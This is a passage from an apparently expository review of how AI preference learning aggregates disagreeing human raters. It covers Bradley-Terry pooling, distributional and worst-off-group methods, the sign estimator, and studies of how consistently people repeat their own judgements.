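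An older and more general objection to averaging is that doubling all of one person's utilities changes none of their preferences but doubles their weight in the average. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) defend averaging with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If individuals and society all obey the axioms of expected utility, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not provide a common scale for those utilities. Giving everyone's utilities the same range would provide one, but with two options, averaging would then amount to a majority vote, which A wins.

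In practice, people do compare strengths of preference, using evidence other than choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Reading an irrelevant paragraph takes them a few seconds, while a poorer student who never hears of the grant may not find a way to pay for college. Few people would refuse to compare those two losses, but doing so requires knowing the consequences, which a record of clicks does not contain.

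### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the student's income. The purpose of the task, a rater's reading of the instructions and momentary slips also count, so the term covers both real differences and noise.

Given unlimited comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, a pooled Bradley-Terry model provably ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. With two options this is a majority vote, but with more, an option's rank depends on what researchers compare it with. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equal groups. One values three replies at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second reply has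 the highest average. The pooled model ranks it first when the third reply makes up 2% of the replies in the data, but ranks the first reply above it when that share is 4%. Shirali and colleagues also estimated utilities for 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing the mix of options would alter the Borda ranking in 306 of them, and the top choice in 136.

No method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous pairwise choices, because populations with different rankings can produce the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for choices without noise, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous choice curve. The population in the opening example chooses A 54% of the time, and so does one in which everyone prefers A by 0.14, but A has the higher average utility only in the second.

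Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose distributional preference learning, which gives each reply a range of scores. In one version, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each reply, and a large standard deviation suggests that hidden context affects how people value it. r² measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between replies rather than from hidden context. They tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined without labels. A second version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions r² was lowest for the combined data, but 0.53 was the value for the combined data in the first and for the harmlessness data alone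 in the second, so no single cut-off identifies a divided dataset. A low r² also does not show whether raters wanted different things or followed different instructions.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead change the goal of training to making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Their method requires data showing which choices came from the same rater. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best explains that rater's choices, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. It then trains the language model to do better for whichever group the model currently serves worst.

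The researchers tested the method with GPT-4 playing raters from two groups with different tastes. A pooled reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% of the time, worse than chance, when the other group was ten times larger. With equal groups, a language model trained on pooled scores beat the original model in 56% of comparisons by one group's standards and 52% by the other's. Training for the worst-off group raised these figures to 57.5% and 60%. They had built the two groups into the simulation, so the test does not show that the method would find real groups.

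### Why a spread needs anchors

Pairwise choices do not determine the size of the spread in a distributional model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study models that give each reply a mean and a standard deviation. The chance of choosing one reply over another depends on the difference between their means divided by √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this ratio unchanged. Rankings within one model and r² also stay the same, but a standard deviation of 2 has no meaning by itself.

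Fang and colleagues add two judgements about each reply on its own: whether it clears a low bar, and whether it clears a high one. These "anchors" give two equations for the two unknowns, the mean and standard deviation of the reply's scores. Fang and colleagues prove that two bars are always enough if the scores follow a bell curve. For example, suppose the bars are at 1 and 3. If 84% of people say a reply clears the low bar and 16% say it clears the high one, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 2 but the standard deviation is 2.

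This works only if the bars mean the same thing to everyone, so the method still faces a form of the problem of comparing people. Existing datasets also rarely include such judgements, so Fang and colleagues created them from the scores of other reward models and of language models acting as judges. Their method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets in which raters often disagreed, but the anchors came from these models rather than from the people whose disagreement the method was meant to measure.

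### What linking a rater's answers buys

Shirali and colleagues ask how much information about raters would be enough. They study direct alignment, the family of methods that includes direct preference optimisation. The least they consider is a record that the same person gave two answers, which need not be to the same question. From many such pairs, a model can learn how one person's answers go together, and so estimate how much the preference gap varies between people. They use this variance, V, to correct the usual formula. If σ is the S-shaped curve and m is the average gap between A and B, the share choosing A is roughly

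σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V

where σ″ measures how the curve bends. In the opening example, m is −0.4 and V is 8.64. Without the correction, the formula predicts that 40% of people will choose A. With it, the prediction is 61%, and the true figure is 54%. The correction accounts for A's majority but overshoots, because the approximation is accurate only when people differ moderately.

With much more information, researchers can recover the average exactly, by having a panel with one member of each type judge every pair and keeping only the unanimous verdicts. The odds that everyone picks A rather than B are the product of the individual odds, and on the Bradley-Terry scale multiplying odds means adding gaps. For the opening example, a panel would have three members who prefer A by 2 and two who prefer B by 4. The gaps add up to −2, so 88% of unanimous panels correctly pick B, though only about one panel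 in 540 is unanimous.

A method is called consistent if it reaches the right answer with unlimited data, and sample-efficient if it makes good use of limited data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any consistent method of this direct kind must discard every comparison on which the panel disagrees. Those comparisons contain information, but using them would bias the result. Fitting a reward model for each type, averaging their scores, and training on the result avoids this problem and uses all the data, but it requires training and storing several models.

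### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep the data anonymous and make an assumption about the population instead. They first show that when the differences between replies follow a bell curve, the standard method recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, with more weight on people whose choices vary more. On a single question, someone who picks a reply 88% of the time has a variance of 0.105, while someone with a firmer preference, who picks it 98% of the time, has a variance of 0.018, about a sixth as much.

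The standard method fits scores to the percentage of people who choose each reply. The sign estimator picks the scores that most often rank the chosen reply higher. Its guarantee requires people's departures from the average to be symmetric, so that for everyone who likes a reply more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. Choices then split evenly between two replies with equal average utility, and a reply with a higher average gets a majority, so the estimator ranks replies correctly by following majorities.

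When utility is a weighted sum of a reply's attributes, the estimator also recovers the relative sizes of the average weights. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Earlier methods that allowed for such varied populations slowed sharply as the number of attributes grew.

The opening example is not symmetric, because 60% of people are 2.4 units further towards A than the average gap of −0.4, and 40% are 3.6 units further towards B. The sign estimator picks A, the majority's choice, as the pooled model does.

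Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from real Americans' survey answers. They did not design the population to be symmetric. The standard method disagreed with the population's average preference on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8%. According to the summary of the 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator*, the estimator also predicted preferences better on real human feedback. That is useful evidence about prediction, but real choices do not reveal average utility, so only a simulation can check whether the estimator recovers it.

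### When a difference is critical, and how much it costs

When a difference is critical, meaning that no single reply is best for every type, we can measure its importance by how much each type loses when everyone gets the same reply. In the opening example, if everyone gets A, each member of the smaller group loses 4 units, an average of 1.6 across the population. If everyone gets B, each member of the larger group loses 2 units, an average of 1.2. Nobody loses anything if each type gets its favourite. The pooled model picks A, so better aggregation could reduce the average loss by 0.4 units by picking B, but the other 1.2 would remain as long as everyone got the same reply.

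Pooling people who differ only in how strongly they prefer the same reply doesn't cause this problem. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found both kinds of difference in real choices. People disagreed about which option was better when they compared chatbot replies or judged whom a self-driving car should save. When they allocated kidneys or donated food, they differed mostly in how strong their preferences were.

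Gölz and colleagues measure the worst case with a ratio they call distortion: the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. They put utilities between 0 and 1 and let β stand for how closely choices follow them. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

for some populations. When β is 5, a person who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. Some populations would then get only about 40% of the best average utility. For large β, the pooled Bradley-Terry method can do at least twice as badly as this bound. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback matches it. That method looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in a vote.

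### Averaging, protecting the worst-off or serving each type

The choice between these goals matters even when everyone's utilities are known. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of people who want a document summarised. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values a long summary at 0, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 4. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0.

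| What people get | First type | Second type | Third type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long summary for all | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium summary for all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short summary for all | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Each type's favourite | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Averaging favours the long or the short summary, while protecting the worst-off favours the medium one. A pooled Bradley-Terry model also picks the medium summary, but only because that summary narrowly beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons.

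Averaging gives everyone equal weight and accounts for how much they care, but it can sacrifice a small group. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) describes a population in which 99% are of one type and 1% are of another, with completely different preferences. Maximising total welfare there means choosing entirely what the 99% prefer. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that if a change benefits one group exactly as much per person as it harms the other, averaging favours the change whenever the losers are a minority.

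Protecting the worst-off group prevents this, but researchers first have to identify that group, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero for comparing groups. In the opening example, suppose the larger group scores A at 2 and B at 0, while the smaller group scores A at 0 and B at 4. The worst-off group then scores 0 under either reply. Adding 1 to both of the larger group's scores makes B the better choice for the worst-off, while adding 1 to both of the smaller group's scores makes it A. Neither addition changes anyone's choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums avoid this problem.

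Measuring each group's loss from its own favourite removes the need for a zero point but still requires common units. Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a floor that doesn't require comparing people, under which nobody should do worse than if the system chose at random. In the opening example, only a coin toss meets this floor, and using it raises the average loss from 1.2 to 1.4. Using estimated preferences for 2,387 raters of chatbot replies, they found that some people fell below the floor under both averaging and pooling. Raising the minimum towards the floor reduced average welfare, mainly because of a few people with unusual preferences. Errors in the estimates matter more here than in an average, because a few people who wrongly appear unusual can change the outcome for everyone.

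Serving each type separately gives the highest average and avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss. It requires knowing each person's type, though not perfectly. In the opening example, a label that identifies each type correctly 80% of the time would cut the average loss from 1.2 to 0.56. A label that is right less than about 57% of the time would be no better than giving everyone B.

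People also belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations, most with too little data to train a separate model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one system that takes all of a person's groups into account. The amount of data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although small groups still require more. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 when everybody got the same mix. If group membership does not help predict preferences, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a single mix.

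Some decisions cannot be divided in this way. A chatbot can write summaries of different lengths, but a hospital with one kidney has to choose one patient. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be better where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

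## Repeat studies: how often people disagree with themselves

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that people have settled preferences and that noise only obscures them. Researchers can check this by asking the same people the same question more than once.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to survey questions at different times, and found that on several political issues the answers correlated only weakly. As Ghafouri and colleagues recount, people asked the same question months apart gave what amounted to random answers, which suggested that many of them had no stable attitude to measure. These are the "non-attitudes" of the fever example. Later survey researchers argued that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that survey results shift dramatically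 when "I don't know" is an option. Well-informed people also give such answers to questions they haven't thought about before.

Psychologists also explain unstable answers by suggesting that people construct a preference when asked for it. In a 1971 experiment, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had rejected. On this account, a person remembers many relevant considerations and answers from whichever ones come to mind. Suppose a parent knows three reasons to favour the direct reply about a fever and one to favour the cautious reply, and each time answers from a single reason picked at random. She will choose the direct reply 75% of the time. Her individual answers are unstable, but the 75% is a real fact about her that a preference model could reasonably learn.

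A person without an opinion has nothing comparable behind her answers, although repeats alone cannot distinguish her from someone who is evenly torn.

### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled to make the repeats harder to spot. The researchers ran two versions of the study and analysed responses from 19 people in the first and 52 in the second.

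When nearly everybody agreed on a pair, people also agreed with themselves at least 99% of the time. One of the harder pairs in the second study was closer:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient A got 53% of all choices. On average, people went against their own more frequent choice 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues report an overall rate of 10–18% for controversial pairs, although their results for individual pairs range only from 10% to 14%. Only five of the 52 people chose consistently on all six pairs.

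A person who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time contradicts herself more often than that when asked twice. Someone who picks B nine times in ten, for example, will give two different answers 18% of the time. For the two patients above, the average stability and its spread imply that people contradicted themselves about a fifth of the time, while two people picked at random would have disagreed about half the time. By the repeat formula, persistent disagreement is then about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The even split therefore came mostly from people who leaned in opposite directions, not from people who could not decide. Still, Boerstler and colleagues rightly warn that so much instability makes it hard to be sure that A is really the more popular choice.

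*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study with a similar design. It described patients by eight details, including past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers only the 404 who completed at least three of the five sessions. If the people who dropped out were less careful, the results understate how noisy ordinary raters are.

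Six pairs appeared twice in each session, and average instability for these pairs ranged from 6% to 20%. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six showings of a pair would score 34% on average, rather than 50%, because one patient usually gets more than half the tosses by luck. Instability of 20% is therefore more than half the level expected from random answers.

### Close calls

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason for these changes. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that differed from their usual choice. For the pair in the table, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the others.

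People changed their answers most often when they seemed to find two patients about equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each detail, then added up the weights to score each patient. As the Bradley-Terry model predicts, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers on the controversial pairs (a correlation of 0.43).

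Keswani and colleagues found the same link, but their measure of difficulty has a weakness. Noise shrinks the fitted weights, so a careless person appears to find everything difficult. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, a step missing from Keswani and colleagues' formula. The design of Keswani and colleagues' pairs provides better evidence, because the researchers fixed in advance how many details favoured each patient. People were more stable when the details split one against seven than when they split two against two or four against four.

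Some of this wavering may be consistent with a settled view. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who considers two patients equally deserving can choose either one without having changed their mind. The form offered no way to say that the patients were equally deserving. An AI system trained on such choices might learn a preference between the patients that nobody holds.

Close calls are also the most informative cases for a preference model. If one patient would gain 25 years and the other none, the choice reveals little about how someone trades years of life against time on the waiting list. A choice between two evenly matched patients reveals more, but people are also most likely to change that answer when asked again.

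### A change of mind or noise?

If a person answers differently in a later session, she may have reconsidered, or she may be tired. Both kidney studies looked for changes in the rules that people seemed to follow. Researchers fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session, then compared what the models from one session and the next predicted for new pairs of patients.

In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs on average, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, partly because 60 choices are too few to estimate a person's rule precisely. Even when the researchers simulated people who followed one fixed rule perfectly, models from different sessions agreed only 89% of the time. The researchers also fitted the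 models that compared different people to all of each person's sessions, which gave those models much more data and less estimation error. The direct repeats show a wider gap between how often people disagree with themselves and how often they disagree with others.

The time between sessions is a better clue to whether people's rules changed. If people followed a fixed rule with some random error, sessions a week apart would differ no more than sessions two days apart. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between a person's models fell as the gap grew, so some people's rules probably drifted. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the gap explains little of the disagreement between sessions.

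Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median by how stable their repeated answers were, and again by how stable their fitted rules were.

| Repeated answers | Fitted rule | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a simple rule and relied more and more on one detail |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complex rule |
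| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many details in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept weighing many details, but changed how much each one counted |

A split at the median would divide any population, so these four groups are not natural types. The evidence of change in the last group is also weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues measured change by adding up the squared differences in each person's estimated weights from session to session, a total that can never fall. It would rise fastest for people with noisy answers, even if their true weights never changed, because their estimated weights would vary more.

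Even a clear trend can have two explanations. People in the first two groups may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers the better guide. Or they may have grown tired and started looking at a single detail, which would make their earlier answers better. Both would produce the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons to tell which explanation is right.

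The reasons people give for their choices also need checking. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each detail had influenced them. Those with the most stable answers gave ratings that differed most from the rules fitted to their choices. They tended to report using more details than their choices showed.

Asking a third time can help distinguish a change of mind from wavering. Someone who chooses A, then B, then B again may have changed their mind, but someone who returns to A was probably wavering. Boerstler and colleagues cite research by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several others, in which 8–20% of participants, depending on the dilemma, switched sides when they answered again. Participants answered a third time about a week later, and those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times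 the odds of changing it again. Only about a sixth of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Most of the changes therefore look more like wavering than considered revisions, at least over a few weeks.

### Predicting people who waver

People whose choices are less stable are harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate preference model for each person, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people in the table's last group than for those in its first. The difference was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model did worse than the individual models for all four groups.

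No model could remove all of this error. If someone departs from her usual choice one time in five when shown the same question, even a perfect model of her will be wrong about that question a fifth of the time. A developer who sees a high error rate for some group of users should find out how often those users contradict themselves before attributing the errors to the model.

Error that grows over time is better evidence that people have changed. Keswani and colleagues trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. In three of four such tests on the least stable group, errors clearly increased with time since training. The same pattern would appear if people answered more carelessly over time, so this test also leaves some doubt about the cause.

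### Near-repeats in chatbot data

Datasets of chatbot ratings rarely include planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched two of them for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. The first was PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated chatbot replies. The second was *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 Americans to rate 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible).

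Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They called a pair of ratings from one person inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same prompt and the same reply. In nearly all the others, the person rated two different replies to the same prompt and may have liked one more. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are included. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues report 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% were inconsistent.

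In PluriHarms, nobody rated the same request twice. Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request that kept the topic but varied the harm, so similar requests can deserve different scores. The 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged four of the seven to differ in substance. In one of these, one request is about how a school records and shares grades, and the other is about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 large gaps were in the direction they expected from the content.

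The other three pairs are a fairer test, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that each pair made the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. Raters may still have noticed a real difference between the two reactor requests, which averaged 80 and 65. Random wavering would have cancelled out across raters, as it nearly did for the other two pairs. One version mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, which may have sounded more like an engineering problem.

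### What the 57% refers to

Ghafouri and colleagues also tried to work out why people were inconsistent. They took the 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM in which the prompt, reply and model were all the same, and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
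| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

The 57% is a share of the 44 cases in the table, which were included because the two scores differed by at least 15 points. People who gave the same reply the same score twice are not in the table, so the 57% is not the share of all ratings with no opinion behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall.

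The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement of what a person could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They assigned categories partly by content, so some link between the two was inevitable, but they present the strong link as evidence that the categories are meaningful. They also describe PRISM scores as holistic ratings of full conversations, so a person might rate the same "You're welcome" lower after a conversation that had gone badly.

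### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters in PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. If they are right, developers who ignore inconsistency may be training chatbots on the wrong verdicts. But this part of their analysis defines inconsistency differently, without using repeated or similar questions.

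They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A high ratio means that knowing the theme does little to predict how that person will rate a request. Suppose one rater gives every request about self-harm between 80 and 90, while another gives 10 to questions about prevention and 90 to questions about methods. The second rater will tend to have the higher ratio, even if she would give the same scores next week. She may just be paying more attention to what each request asks for.

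Raters with high ratios also gave lower harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive verdicts. It could equally mean that some people really are more permissive and judge requests case by case. Removing these people would then make the remaining raters look more consistent by excluding one side of a disagreement. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, so permissiveness is not purely random. However, rater traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Traits also hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio, so the filter would not obviously remove any particular demographic group.

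The headline numbers are also larger than the effect of the filter. The 13.2-point figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In simulations of majority verdicts with five raters each, 17 verdicts changed when all five came from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when all five came from the less consistent half. Out of 150 requests, 17 is 11%. The two counts together make 18.7%, as would 17 out of 91 requests if the analysis had left some out. Verdicts were easy to change because Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests.

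Asking the excluded raters the same questions again would show whether they had stable views. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, which would add roughly 5–10% to the cost of data collection. They suggest 15–20 repeats per rater, which is enough to estimate noise across a whole dataset but not to judge individuals. If a rater contradicts herself on 4 of 20 repeats, the margin of error on that 20% rate is about 18 percentage points either way.

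### Does thinking again help?

Researchers can let people revise inconsistent answers instead of removing those answers. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of moral cases. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, but participants initially rated them differently 62% of the time, counting any difference on a six-point scale.

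Everyone then judged the cases again. Inconsistency fell by 23% on average when the cases appeared on separate screens, and by 38% when each pair appeared together. A third group also saw their own first answers and had to say whether these were consistent. Their inconsistency fell by 48%, but the difference from 38% was not statistically significant. The measure covered all five pairs, including those people had first judged consistently, so new random answers would not have lowered it.

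Reconsideration therefore removes some inconsistency, especially when people see the cases side by side. But 30% of the initial inconsistencies did not change, and 7% got worse. Showing two cases together also hints that they should get the same answer, so some participants may have matched their ratings without thinking harder about the cases. Researchers could test this by having participants rate the cases separately a month later and checking whether the revised judgements last.

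### Consistent answers to different questions

Repeating a question cannot detect the failures of measurement invariance described earlier, in which people consistently read a question differently from one another. This can also happen with harm ratings. Suppose two people rate the reactor request in PluriHarms. One thinks about how bad a nuclear accident would be and gives it 100. The other thinks about how likely it is that someone typing into a chatbot can control a reactor, and gives it 5. If each gives the same score every time, the repeat formula will count the whole difference as persistent disagreement, even though they might agree about both the severity and the likelihood.

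Researchers could check this by asking separately how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is. If the two people's answers then matched, the original gap would have come from different interpretations of the word "harmful".

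## Studies with many raters: how much group membership explains

Repeat studies compare each person's judgments with their own earlier ones. To compare different people, researchers ideally need several of them to judge the same item (a text, conversation or pair of replies). Some of the best-known datasets contain few items that several people judged.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes 8,011 conversations that 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers held with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants wrote an opening message on any subject they liked and received up to four replies, each from a different model. They rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. A code links each person's ratings to their answers to a detailed survey about their background and values. The British and American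 samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the dataset as a whole leans towards white, Western and educated people.

PRISM is well suited to learning what one person likes, because each participant scores several replies to the same message. Comparing groups is harder, because they may ask about different things. Suppose older participants mostly ask about their health and give an average score of 60, while younger ones ask about films and give 70. The older group may be harder to please, or chatbots may be worse at health questions. Kirk and colleagues found that some groups favoured some topics, although a mixture of people discussed every topic.

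In other datasets, several people rated each item. The averages for the last three datasets in this table come from the test sets used in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Dataset | What people judge | People per item |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Replies to their own messages | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Pairs of chatbot replies | 3 to 5 |
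| MultiPref | Pairs of chatbot replies | 4 (two crowdworkers and two experts) |
| POPQUORN | Offensiveness of online comments | About 9 |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness of posts, with raters from 21 countries | About 33 |
| DICES | Safety of conversations with an AI system | About 81 |

Even 81 raters are too few to compare groups on a single item, because two groups of about 40 can easily differ by 15 percentage points by chance. D3CODE has between one and two raters per country for each post. Researchers therefore have to average over many items, which can hide a group difference that is large on a few items or changes direction from item to item.

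### Why raters split

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces disagreement to the item, the task and the rater. It also separates systematic variation from random variation. A preference model could learn only the systematic kind, but the two are hard to tell apart once the ratings have been collected.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to do this for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 in *Diverging Preferences*. They counted a pair of replies as divergent if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent. They then read samples of these pairs and looked for reasons for the disagreement, and a pair could have more than one.

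| Apparent reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The remaining reasons concerned refusals, such as whether a chatbot should have declined a request or how politely it did so.

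Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite this work as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of cases. But the "errors" in the table are the chatbots' own, such as invented facts, which some raters missed or minded less than others did. The table has no category for raters who misclicked or stopped reading halfway, so it doesn't measure how common such slips are.

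The method would also struggle to detect them, because two replies nearly always differ in length or layout, and a researcher looking for a reason can find one even when a rater clicked at random. Counting the same features in pairs where raters agreed would be a useful check. If half of those pairs also differed noticeably in length, the 38% and 44% would explain little. The analysis does show a plausible reason for most of the splits, so discarding them all as noise is a poor default.

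Some disagreement probably reflects hesitation or partial reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs of replies on a page that blurred the text until the reader moved a mouse over it. Raters agreed less on pairs that took them longer to read, and they often skipped the ends of replies. Two people who want the same thing may choose differently if only one of them reads far enough to see a mistake in the last paragraph.

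Ordinary reward models are poor at identifying pairs of replies that divide raters. Zhang and colleagues found that these models scored one reply above the other by about as much when raters had split as when they had agreed, even after training on every rater's answer instead of the majority's. A model that gave each reply a range of scores was better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair.

### Ranking chatbots for 22 groups

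Researchers can let people choose their own topics and still learn whether groups prefer different chatbots, as long as enough people compare each pair of models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this with 23,404 people in Britain and the United States and 28 language models, in a project called HUMAINE. The authors work for Prolific, the company they used to recruit the participants. Each person talked to two unnamed models at once, sending both the same messages for at least three turns. They then chose a winner or declared a tie, both overall and for four narrower qualities, such as communication style.

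The researchers recruited people from 22 groups. Six were defined by country and age band, eight by ethnicity and eight by political affiliation, so one person could belong to three. They then compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The two ranks differed by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups.

The model Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older people in both countries. Young and old Americans seem to differ in an important way, since each group has a different top model.

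Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because models that people like almost equally may be several places apart. Petrova and colleagues report that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so small chance differences could reorder them. Assigning people to groups at random and recalculating the ranks would show how much of the 2.8 places could be due to chance. The contrast between age and the other two traits is better evidence than the 2.8 places alone, because the groups were of similar size and chance should have affected all three traits about equally.

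Even a reliable difference between age groups could come from the questions people asked. If older people asked more about health, Magistral may have dropped in their ranking because it was worse at health questions, and a young person with a health question might have rated it lower too. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group, which could mean that they saw less difference between the models or were more willing to choose a tie.

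### 616 chances of a false alarm

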